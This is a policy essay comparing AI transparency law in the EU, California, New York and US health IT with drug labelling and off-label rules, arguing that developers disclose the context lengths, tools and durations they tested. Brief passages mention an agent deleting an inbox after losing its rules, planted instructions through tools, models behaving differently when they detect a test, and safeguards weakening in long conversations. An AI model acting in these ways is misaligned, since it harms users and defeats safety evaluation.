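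The Code requires enough computing power for "sufficiently long model evaluation runs" but does not specify how long that is. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations, but this is time for testers to design, run and analyse the tests. An evaluation could therefore meet the minimum even if each task took the model only five minutes.

Developers must also ensure that their tests are a reasonable guide to their models' behaviour outside the tests. The Code suggests showing this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real use and how varied it is. A developer that followed this suggestion carefully would probably record lengths and durations, but it could choose another method.

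The AI Office could work out some of these figures itself. The Model Report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and these can be full records of an agent's steps. Five random records are enough to give a rough idea of typical length. The chance that the median length lies between the shortest and the longest of them is

$$1-2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 94\%$$

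because the range misses the median only if all five records fall on the same side of it. The calculation assumes independent samples of complete runs. Five records say much less about the longest run in the evaluation, but the AI Office can request more.

Developers must give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they release the model, without redactions except where national security law requires them. A developer that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days to submit the full report, but must immediately provide an interim report that includes the conditions under which the developer's justification would fail.

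The public may see very little of this. Developers have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove commercially sensitive information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't specifically require it to include the conditions for failure. A business that leaves an agent running overnight might therefore never learn that the developer had identified long jobs as a problem.

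The Model Report also covers only large-scale harm. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For manipulation, it mentions multi-turn conversations. An agent's deletion of one person's inbox after compaction would normally fall outside this assessment, even though the incident might reveal a weakness that matters elsewhere.

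The Code has stronger rules on changes after release. A developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined the justification. Examples include access to additional tools, more computing power while the model is running and new ways of building the model into products. Turning a chat model into an always-on agent could involve all three. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

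### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. The report must state the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use.

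A condition of use differs from a test condition. A developer that forbids customers to run an agent for more than eight hours without supervision must publish that restriction, but one that tests its agents for an hour and then allows them to run for a week has no restriction to publish under that item. "Long-running software engineering" would be an acceptable intended use whether or not anyone had tested the model's safety in a long engineering job.

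Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage such risks. The law defines catastrophic risk to include only certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't require the summaries to state how long the tests were.

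SB 53 allows developers to include the required information in a system card, so the public can read it alongside the safety results. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that claimed to have tested a model for ten-hour cyberattacks when its longest test lasted ten minutes could face a civil penalty. Claims about more ordinary performance fall under consumer-protection law instead.

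The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have required large developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to replicate them. Replicating a test of an agent requires knowing its tools and stopping point, so the records would have contained much of the information needed to state a tested range. But the developers would have kept the records themselves, and customers would have had no general right to see them.

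Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Like SB 53, it does not separately require developers to publish the context lengths, tool setups or task durations used in safety tests.

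### Could federal law override the states?

Congress can override state laws on AI, a power known as pre-emption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of pre-emption argued that developers shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Opponents objected that the moratorium would block state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

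In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress recommendations for a pre-emption law.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain binding unless Congress or a federal agency with the necessary authority overrides them, or a court blocks them. A national standard could go further than either law and require developers to disclose the ranges of conditions they tested. Or it could require less and prevent states from adding to it, so a developer that favours a national standard may not favour more disclosure.

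### A detailed rule that is about to end

HTI-1, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), required health software developers to describe their tests. ONC runs a certification programme for health software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the programme is voluntary, but that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

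Since January 1, 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis, has had to provide 31 pieces of information called source attributes. These cover the tool's developer and funding, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer validated and will maintain it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

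One category covers out-of-scope uses, meaning tasks, situations or populations for which the developer warns against using the tool. For example, a developer that has validated a sepsis alert only in adults can use this category to warn against relying on the alert for children. HTI-1 also requires software to indicate when certain information isn't available, including information about external validation. A doctor can then see that the information is missing without searching a long document for it.

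A language-model developer could do much the same by writing "no information" beside "refusal above 500,000 tokens". But ONC designed the attributes mainly for tools that make predictions from a patient's data. None of the 31 specifically covers conversation length or how long an agent works unsupervised, though a developer could mention either under known limits or out-of-scope uses.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes, which it calls AI "model cards", as part of a wider rule named HTI-5. The proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revised seven. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule, announced on October 26, 2026, removes 14 criteria and revises seven. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health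 IT certification requirements*, describes this as significantly scaled back from the proposal. The final rule still eliminates the model cards, along with a requirement that developers apply risk management to their predictive tools.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) justifies the final rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and increase competition. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion for the whole rule. That figure doesn't show what the model cards cost or whether they helped doctors and hospitals make better decisions.

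Most of HTI-5, published on October 28, 2026, takes effect on December 27, and the rest on January 1, 2027. The source attributes will therefore have been mandatory for about two years. Developers can continue to provide them voluntarily, and a hospital with enough bargaining power can still demand them in a contract.

The table shows how far each rule covers the three dimensions of a tested range. Where a dimension is marked "Not named", a developer might still have to mention it under a more general requirement.

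| Rule | Who must state what | Who receives it | Length | Tools | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 (from December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products) | Sellers of high-risk systems: tested performance and circumstances that may affect it | Organisations using the system | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XII (since August 2, 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models: capabilities, limitations and integration details | Companies building on the model | Maximum input size, not tested length | Tools needed for integration, not tools tested | Not named |
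| AI Act, Article 53 and Annex XI (since August 2, 2025) | Developers of general-purpose models: testing process and results, with more detail for systemic-risk models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Not named | Tools needed for integration, not tools tested | Not named |
| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter (voluntary) | Developers of systemic-risk models: test methods, results and conditions under which the safety justification would fail | AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | Not named | Tests must match expected use | "Sufficiently long" runs, with no figure |
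| SB 53 (since January 1, 2026) | Frontier developers: intended uses and conditions of use; large ones also summarise catastrophic-risk assessments | Public | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large frontier developers: safety framework and transparency reports similar to California's | Public and state regulators | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| HTI-1 source attributes (ending by January 1, 2027) | Developers of certified health software: validation, known limits and out-of-scope uses | Users of the software | Not named | Not named | Not named |

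## How do drug labels state the limits of what was tested?

American law requires drug companies to disclose certain gaps in their evidence. If a company lacks adequate evidence about a drug's use in children, for example, the label must normally include the sentence "Safety and effectiveness in pediatric patients have not been established." None of the AI rules requires an equivalent sentence about million-token inputs or jobs that run overnight.

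The "label" of a prescription drug is a long technical document for doctors, not the sticker on the bottle. According to RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, companies must submit this document to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as part of the basis for a drug's approval.

### What the rule requires

Section 201.57 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) sets out what a drug label must contain. The label lists the drug's indications, which are the conditions it treats. For most drugs, each indication needs support from "adequate and well-controlled studies", and the company can't suggest other uses elsewhere in the label. If the evidence covers only some patients, such as those with mild disease, the company must describe that limitation. Doctors can still prescribe the drug for other purposes. If a common use of this kind carries a significant risk, FDA can require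 a warning about it.

The dosage section gives the recommended dose and, where appropriate, "An upper limit beyond which safety and effectiveness have not been established". A developer would write something similar about context length. The provision on time is weaker because it calls for the usual duration of treatment "when treatment duration should be limited", which doesn't clearly cover a drug that a company tested for 12 weeks and patients take for years. A doctor may have to look for the length of the trials in the clinical studies section, which describes the design, participants and results of the most useful ones.

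The rule is strictest about particular groups of patients. Besides the sentence about children, the company must state when there are no human data on use in pregnancy, and when the trials included too few people aged 65 or over to show whether they respond differently. If the trials included enough older people, the label must give their number or percentage. A company can propose other wording, or ask to omit a statement about children or older people, but it has to give reasons and the FDA decides.

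The labeling rule names a few important patient groups in advance and requires an entry for each. Companies don't have to list everything they never tested, which would be impossible. A similar rule for AI could name a few context lengths, tool setups and task durations, and require developers to report a result for each one or state that they didn't test it.

The contraindications section of a drug label lists the situations in which nobody should use the drug. It covers "Known hazards and not theoretical possibilities", and if the company knows of none, it writes "None". This means that nobody has found such a hazard, which may reflect extensive testing or very little.

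### How trials became the label for Ambien

Ambien (zolpidem) is a sleeping pill that FDA first approved in 1992. The table uses two versions of its label, both titled *AMBIEN (zolpidem tartrate) tablets, for oral use, C-IV*, one from FDA (December 2016) and one from Cosette Pharmaceuticals (2025).

| Evidence | Label text |
|---|---|
| The main trials of effectiveness lasted four to five weeks | For short-term treatment; helped people fall asleep faster for up to 35 days |
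| Patients in US trials before approval took between 1.25 and 90 mg | No more than 10 mg a day |
| Women clear the drug from their bodies more slowly | Start with 5 mg for women, and 5 or 10 mg for men |
| 7% of children in one trial had hallucinations, compared with none on placebo | Safety and effectiveness not established in children |
| Other sedating drugs may add to the effect | Lower doses may be necessary in combination |

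The 10 mg limit is far below the highest dose tested. Companies can test a drug at doses they don't recommend and use the results to help choose a limit. Similarly, an AI developer could test a model's refusals on inputs of 500,000 tokens, find that they weaken, and recommend a maximum of 200,000. The developer should publish both numbers, because customers who saw only the recommendation couldn't tell whether the model had failed on longer inputs or had never been tested on them.

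Researchers tested Ambien in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and some of the children had hallucinations. The 2016 label's entry for children reports this alongside the standard phrase "not established." Without that detail, a doctor could assume that nobody had tried the drug in children.

The label also reports side effects separately for short and long treatment. In trials of up to 10 nights, the side effects that were significantly more common than with placebo were drowsiness (2% of patients), dizziness (1%) and diarrhoea (1%). In trials of 28 to 35 nights, they were dizziness (5%) and "drugged feelings" (3%). Someone who saw only the first set of results would have underestimated how common dizziness was in longer treatment. Developers could report an agent's violations in the same way, with one rate for ten-minute jobs and another for ten-hour jobs.

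Doctors should reassess a patient whose insomnia persists after 7 to 10 days, well within the 35 days for which the drug was tested. Evidence that a drug works for a month doesn't mean a patient should go a month without a check-up. Similarly, an AI agent that behaved well in eight-hour tests might still need a person to check its work after two hours.

The 2016 label warns that the trial figures "cannot be used to predict the incidence of side effects" in ordinary practice, where patients and other conditions differ from those in the trials. It also cautions against comparing the figures with those from other drugs' trials. Even if a company states precisely what it tested, a doctor or a deployer cannot tell from that statement how often things will go wrong in actual use.

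### Changes after approval

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Labeling Requirements for Prescription Drugs and/or Insulin* requires a company to update its label when new information makes the label inaccurate, false or misleading. The company must add a warning about a serious hazard "as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association", without waiting for proof. The first page of the label lists recent major changes with their dates.

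In 2016, Ambien's label had an ordinary warning about "sleep-driving" and similar behaviour, and advised doctors to strongly consider stopping the drug after an episode. By 2025, the label began with a boxed warning, the most prominent kind, that such episodes had led to serious injuries and deaths. Patients must now stop taking the drug immediately after an episode and never use it again. Reports from ordinary use had shown that episodes could happen at recommended doses, with or without alcohol. The 2025 label also recommends against long-term use, advice missing from the 2016 dosage section.

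Trials can easily miss a rare reaction. About 3,660 patients took zolpidem in the US and foreign trials described in the 2016 label. If a reaction affected one patient in 5,000, the chance of seeing no cases at all would be

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{5000}\right)^{3660} \approx 48\%$$

Zolpidem is the same substance it was in 1992, so reports from millions of later patients can reveal what the trials missed. AI models change much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A failure that customers found in Fable 5 may or may not exist in Fable 5.2, so a developer would have to retest each new model for old problems before keeping or dropping a warning.

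### Dose, duration and interactions

Context length, like dose, is an amount that a company can limit. But every milligram of zolpidem has the same composition, while tokens can hold any kind of text. Higher doses also usually bring more side effects, whereas a longer history can make a model safer or less safe, depending on what it contains.

Effects can build up over a course of treatment or an agent's long job. Cosette warns that the risk of dependence on Ambien grows with the length of treatment. Patients take one dose of Ambien a day, but what an agent does in a day varies. Because compaction can delete an agent's rules, the number of compactions may be a better equivalent to days of treatment than the number of hours worked.

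The tools an AI model uses are comparable to the other medicines a patient takes. The drug labeling rule covers interactions "either observed or predicted", and companies can often predict them because they know how the body processes a drug. For example, drugs that inhibit an enzyme called CYP3A4 can strengthen the effect of zolpidem, so one warning covers all of them, including some that nobody has tested with zolpidem.

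Developers have no equally good theory of tools, but they could group tools by what they allow an agent to do. Any tool that brings in text from strangers can expose an agent to planted instructions, and any tool that spends money makes mistakes more expensive. A developer could test a few tools in a group and warn about the whole group. It couldn't assume the same failure rate for all of them, since attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded at very different rates in different setups.

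### How the law got more drugs tested in children

A label that states what wasn't tested informs doctors, but it doesn't require anyone to do the missing tests. Before 1997, more than 80% of approved drugs had no labelling information specific to children, according to FDA. In 1997, Congress made companies that carried out paediatric studies at FDA's request eligible for six more months of market exclusivity, which delays competition from generic copies. FDA then tried to make some studies compulsory, but in 2002 a federal court ruled that it had exceeded its authority. Congress gave FDA that authority in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003.

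Both approaches remain in force. FDA's *Advancing Medicines for Children* (2025) explains that the compulsory studies cover only the uses approved in adults and earn no reward. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from these studies, apart from certain cancer drugs. Studies done for the reward, which is now part of the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, can cover rare diseases and additional uses. Under either law, companies must describe the results in the label, whether positive, negative or inconclusive.

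FDA counted 1,313 paediatric label changes from 1998 to 2024. The 2003 requirement alone accounted for 838 of them (64%), the reward alone for 261 (20%), and the two together for 132 (10%). The rest came from FDA's earlier rule or a programme for drugs whose patents have expired. At FDA's *Interested Parties Meeting* (2025), Dionna Green, who directs the agency's Office of Pediatric Therapeutics, concluded that the requirement drives paediatric drug development much more than the reward does. The two laws cover different studies, so their counts aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large. At the same meeting, in September 2025, a speaker for the American Academy of Pediatrics put the total so far at more than 1,335.

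FDA's *Pediatric Labeling Changes* notes that one product can count several times in these totals, for example after a study in older children and again after a study in younger ones. A labeling change can also give doctors useful information without showing that the drug works in children. FDA's *Annual Pediatric Labeling Changes Summary Through 2021* lists 77 changes under the reward law from 2007 to 2021, and 39 of them included a finding that safety and effectiveness were not established.

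Many of the required pediatric studies are late. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, followed 166 new drugs approved between 2011 and 2023. Of 222 studies due by the end of 2024, companies completed only 24.3% by the original deadline, and the FDA had extended the deadlines for more than half. Ten years after approval, about 53% of the drugs had any label change based on the required studies, although all the studies were due by then for about 90% of the drugs.

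Unfavourable findings took longest to reach the label, leaving doctors without those warnings in the meantime. Approvals for use in children took an average of 5.7 years, compared with 8.3 years for additions reflecting a lack of safety or benefit. McGonigle and colleagues could not determine from the FDA's public data why the delays occurred, so the difference doesn't prove that companies held back bad results.

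FDA had few ways to punish companies that missed deadlines for pediatric research once a drug was on sale. MichBio's *Give Kids a Chance* describes legislation that authorises enforcement when a company misses its obligations and hasn't shown due diligence. By May 2026, FDA's public table of missed deadlines had 195 entries, according to Pharma Now's *FDA's 195-entry PREA table signals tighter pediatric enforcement* (2026).

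A similar duty for AI would have to apply before release. McGonigle and colleagues found that the required paediatric studies were planned to take 5.6 years on average. Even a one-year deadline would be too late for a model that its developer replaces after three months. AI developers have less excuse for delay than drug companies, because they can run many ten-hour jobs at once and don't need to recruit children. The six-month reward would be hard to copy, since AI developers have no comparable period of exclusivity for a government to extend.

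### Prescription labels for AI

In *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health* (2024), Elaine Nsoesie of Boston University and Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT proposed labels for medical AI systems, modelled on those of prescription drugs. The headings would include approved usage, potential side effects, completed studies and "ingredients", such as the data that went into the model.

Ghassemi said in MIT News' *3 Questions* that the label should make clear the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. A hospital needs to know when the training data were collected, because medical practice was different during the Covid-19 pandemic, and where, because models often do worse in a new location.

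Ghassemi acknowledges that time and place may be less informative for generative models, which can do many different tasks. For these models, the proposal relies more on separating approved from unapproved uses. For example, the label for a model evaluated for turning a doctor's notes into billing codes could disclose that the model tends to overbill for certain conditions. A hospital shouldn't use that model to decide which patients see a specialist, even though the model would produce an answer.

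This handles a change of task well, but conditions can also change within a task. The billing model might be reliable for a single visit and unreliable after 300 patient records in one session. A label that simply approves "billing codes" wouldn't distinguish between them, since both are billing. Ghassemi's heading for completed studies could include the number of records tested per session, and the heading for approved usage could set a limit.

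Ghassemi wants developers and deployers to draft the label, and someone to validate its claims before anyone uses the system. In health care, agencies of the US Department of Health and Human Services could take part. Ghassemi also expects mandatory disclosure to change what developers do, because a developer who must disclose that a model was trained only on data from male chatbot users might collect better data. The history of paediatric drugs suggests some caution about that expectation, since the largest share of label changes followed a legal requirement to run studies.

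Other researchers have suggested similar labels. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* described a "Model Facts" label for doctors in 2020. A 2026 proposal for mental-health apps, *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology*, acknowledges that adoption would be voluntary for now and that developers may not have the data to fill in every field. The drug rule deals with missing data by requiring a standard sentence.

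### Where the comparison breaks down

A 10 mg Ambien tablet contains a known amount of one active ingredient, and its label lists the other ingredients. A model's weights can be just as fixed, but the developer or deployer can change the software around them overnight. A label for an AI product would have to identify both the model and the software around it, and expire when an important part of either changed.

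Ambien also has a narrow purpose, to help people with insomnia fall asleep, so researchers know whom to recruit and what to measure. Testers have much less to go on when an AI model's purpose is "software engineering" or "office work." The comparison with drug labels works best for AI products with one job, such as an agent that handles refunds, and worst for a general assistant.

Controlled trials let researchers separate a drug's effects from problems that patients would have had anyway. In Ambien's short trials, 7% of patients on the drug had headaches, but so did 6% of those on placebo. AI developers can run even tighter comparisons, because they can give the same model the same request thousands of times and change only the length of the text before it. But a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently, and its developer can't reliably prevent this. Drug companies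 can largely avoid this problem by blinding their trials, so that patients don't know whether they are taking the drug or the placebo.

Drug labels differ from AI system cards most in who controls the wording. A drug company can't replace "not established" with "no problems observed" unless the FDA agrees. AI developers write their own system cards, and no regulator has to approve the text. A developer that had never run a job for longer than an hour could truthfully write that it had seen no safety problems in longer jobs.

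## Who answers for use outside the tested range?

In the United States, a doctor may prescribe an approved drug at a dose, or for a purpose or patient group, that its label doesn't cover, though the drug's maker may not freely promote that use. The FDA controls what the company sells and what the label contains, but it generally leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, who knows the patient and can be sued for a careless decision.

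AI has no such division of labour. A developer can test a model for safety on one-hour jobs, then advertise it for jobs that take days, and anyone with an account can use it for those longer jobs. If the model does damage on the third day, it isn't obvious whether the developer, the deployer or the user is at fault.

### Off-label prescribing in practice

Doctors often have good reasons to prescribe a drug off-label. A cancer patient may not live long enough for FDA to approve a new use of an old drug. In *Amarin Pharma, Inc. v. United States Food & Drug Administration* (2015), a federal district court in New York noted that FDA had approved the drug Gemzar for four types of cancer, while Medicare, the public insurance programme, covered it for a dozen others.

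Much off-label use has weaker support. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used nationally representative data from 2001 on 160 common drugs. It sorted each pairing of a drug with a diagnosis into approved uses, off-label uses with strong scientific support, and off-label uses with little or none. About 21% of all use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no support (95% confidence interval 61% to 84%), so poorly supported off-label use made up about 15% of all use. Because the study classified uses by diagnosis, it could easily have missed approved treatments given at untested doses, which are a closer parallel to giving an AI model a familiar task that runs longer than it was tested for.

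The best-known evidence of harm comes from Quebec. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed 46,021 primary care patients there, using electronic records in which doctors had noted the reason for each prescription. HMP Global Learning Network reports that 11.8% of the 151,305 prescriptions were off-label and that 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence.

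| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Adjusted risk relative to on-label use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| All off-label | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label, without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |
| Off-label, with strong evidence | Not given in the abstract | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |

Off-label use came with about seven more adverse events than on-label use for every 10,000 patients treated for a month. The excess was concentrated in uses without strong evidence. For off-label uses with strong evidence, Eguale and colleagues found no clear difference from on-label use, although their confidence interval includes a risk up to 38% higher.

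Nobody assigned these patients to treatments at random. Dreischulte, a commentator in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, points out that patients who receive drugs off-label are likely to be more vulnerable in the first place, which may be why companies left them out of their trials. Eguale and colleagues adjusted for several differences between patients but can't have accounted for all of them.

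If the pattern is real, it suggests that going outside a label is much less dangerous when there is good evidence about the new use. When a developer has tested an agent for one hour and a deployer runs it for ten, the deployer could supply that evidence with its own tests. But in the same studies, most off-label prescribing by doctors lacked strong evidence, and there is little reason to expect companies under pressure to automate tasks like invoicing to be more cautious.

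### What a maker may tell the doctor

American drug law doesn't expressly forbid off-label promotion, but FDA has effectively prohibited it through the law's labeling rules. A drug's label must contain adequate directions for each intended use, and a company's sales talk can be evidence of what it intends. If the company promotes a use that FDA hasn't approved, the label will have no directions for that use. The drug then counts as "misbranded", and selling a misbranded drug is a crime. Prosecutors used this theory to win large penalties. According to the Amarin opinion, GlaxoSmithKline paid a $1 billion fine and forfeiture in 2012, partly for promoting the antidepressant Paxil for patients under 18. Abbott paid a $500 million fine the same year, and Allergan paid $375 million in 2010.

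In 2005 Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, told a doctor that Xyrem, a powerful sedative approved for certain patients with narcolepsy, could also help with chronic pain and fatigue. The doctor was cooperating with the government and recorded him. Xyrem carried a boxed warning that its safety was not established in patients under 16, but Caronia mentioned reports of patients as young as 14 and called it "a very safe drug". A jury convicted him of conspiracy, and he received a year's probation, but he later challenged the conviction successfully.

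In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a divided Second Circuit panel threw out the conviction. The majority treated the case as one about truthful speech. It accepted that the government had a substantial interest in drug safety, but held that banning promotion did little to advance that interest while off-label use remained legal. Doctors and academics could discuss the same use freely, and only the manufacturer was barred from promoting it. The majority also thought the government had passed over less restrictive options, including disclaimers, safety tiers for off-label uses, caps on off-label prescriptions, and outright bans on the most worrying uses.

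The ruling was narrower than some of the publicity suggested. Bexis (2012), writing on a blog about drug and device law, warned that truthful off-label promotion had not become legal, since the court had reversed one man's conviction and had not ordered FDA to do anything. The majority also assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors could still use promotional speech as evidence of a drug's intended use.

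Amarin then asked a court for permission before telling doctors about an unapproved use of its fish-oil drug, Vascepa. FDA had approved the drug for patients with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. A trial had shown that it also lowered triglycerides in patients with less extreme levels who were already taking statins, but nobody knew whether this prevented heart attacks, and FDA declined to approve the use. The court ruled that Amarin could tell doctors about the trial if it included a set of disclosures.

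Judge Paul Engelmayer edited the disclosures almost line by line. The FDA had proposed saying that the available evidence did not establish a reduction in heart risk. Amarin objected that this sounded as if researchers had shown the drug didn't work. Engelmayer agreed that the wording could mislead and chose "current uncertainty" instead, but changed Amarin's "benefit" to "benefit, if any". The final text for doctors included the statement that "No prospective study has been conducted" to test for a benefit. A developer describing a model's behaviour beyond 200,000 tokens would need the same care not to imply that the model either fails or probably works there.

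Vascepa also shows why an untested use shouldn't be assumed to be bad. In a large trial reported in 2018, patients taking it had about 25% fewer cardiovascular events than those on placebo. The FDA approved a version of the use in 2019, although some researchers argued that the mineral oil in the placebo had exaggerated the benefit. Engelmayer had expected the evidence to change and made Amarin responsible for keeping its statements accurate as new studies appeared.

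FDA has since moved partway towards the courts' position. In January 2025 it issued final guidance, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information*, on sharing published research about unapproved uses with doctors. FDA says that if a company follows the guidance, it won't treat the communication alone as evidence of a new intended use. The company should state that FDA hasn't approved the use and that its safety and effectiveness haven't been established. It should also describe known serious risks, the limitations of each study, and any sound studies that reached the opposite conclusion.

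FDA estimated that adding the "not established" statement would take six minutes per communication, and that describing a study's design, results and limitations when the publication omits them would take 2.75 hours. The guidance is not binding. FDA said it would not implement the guidance until the White House budget office had approved the information requirements, and its web page still carried that notice in March 2026.

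McDermott's *FDA Relaxes Critical Positions on Use of Scientific Information in Off-Label Communications* (2025) explains that a company may summarise the science, but that the policy does not protect celebrity endorsements, premium offers or promotional tag lines. The company should also keep the material separate from its ordinary advertising. The guidance covers communications to doctors and other health professionals, not patients. A separate draft in the Federal Register (2026) deals with insurers and similar bodies that have expertise in health economics.

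For AI, these cases suggest that a law forbidding developers to advertise their models for longer use than they tested would face a serious free-speech challenge if the advertisements were truthful. A law requiring developers to add a fact would have better prospects, since the court in *Caronia* listed disclaimers among the acceptable alternatives. The Supreme Court has allowed governments to require purely factual, uncontroversial information in advertising since *Zauderer* in 1985. Developers could still cite a 2024 ruling in which another federal appeals court sided with X, formerly Twitter, against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. "We tested refusal up to 200,000 tokens" is much closer to an ordinary product fact than a definition of hate speech is, but that might not be true of a required statement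 that a model is "unsafe" at greater lengths.

### Who plays the doctor?

When a patient sues a drug company for failing to warn of a risk, most US states apply the learned-intermediary doctrine. The company meets its duty by giving an adequate warning to the prescribing doctor, who then decides what the patient needs to know. The doctrine depends on the doctor being able to understand the warning and act on it. Courts have made exceptions where nobody fills that role, for example at mass vaccinations. In 1999 New Jersey's highest court refused to give the doctrine's usual protection to a company that had advertised a contraceptive implant directly to women.

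A similar rule covers some ordinary products. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), California's Supreme Court held that a supplier of a hazardous material can sometimes rely on the buyer to warn later users. The supplier must either warn the buyer or know that the buyer is or should be aware of the danger. It must also have good reason to trust the buyer to pass the warning on.

An AI developer could try to use this reasoning when it sells a model to a business. The comparison is stronger for some customers than for others.

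| | Doctor | Business deploying an agent | Consumer using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Medical training and a licence | Varies from expert engineers to none | None required |
| Information available | Drug label and medical journals | System card, contract and its own tests | Product page and warnings in the app |
| What they can change | Drug, dose, length of treatment | Session length, tools, permissions, monitoring | Little beyond starting a new conversation |
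| Who may be harmed | The patient | The business, its customers and outsiders | The user and people close to the user |

A bank with its own AI engineers could plausibly fill the doctor's role. If a developer told the bank that nobody had tested whether an agent stays within spending limits in sessions longer than two hours, the bank could end sessions at two hours or run longer tests. A three-person plumbing firm that buys an invoicing agent couldn't do much with the same information. If someone else built the agent from the developer's model, that builder is best placed to test and limit it.

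Even a doctor may not be a learned intermediary for AI. Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, argues that health professionals may not be able to make a fully informed decision about using an AI device off-label, because they are not AI specialists and often can't see how the device reaches its results. Medical training helps a doctor judge whether a drug that works in adults will work in a teenager, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a model that is reliable for 20 patient records will be reliable for 300.

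Consumers usually have no intermediary, and some use a chatbot in place of one. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which parents allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure medicine and was effectively practising medicine without a licence. If they are right, the product was acting as the doctor, so a doctrine based on the doctor's independent judgement would make no sense there.

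### Long conversations and the Raine lawsuit

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 26, 2025 blog post about users in distress, that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

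This was an unusually direct admission that safety depends on conversation length, and it came close to describing the edge of a tested range. But the post didn't include failure rates or the number of messages or tokens at which the safeguards weakened. A parent could learn that long conversations carried more risk, but not whether "long" meant 50 messages or 5,000.

The same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. The Raines allege that over months of conversations, ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking and gave him harmful information, and that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o to market despite safety concerns. Their claims include defective design and failure to warn.

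OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing in November 2025. It argued that Adam's death resulted in part from his misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT. It also said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use, which prohibited anyone under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent and prohibited all users from bypassing its safeguards. No judge or jury had yet decided whether the family's allegations were true.

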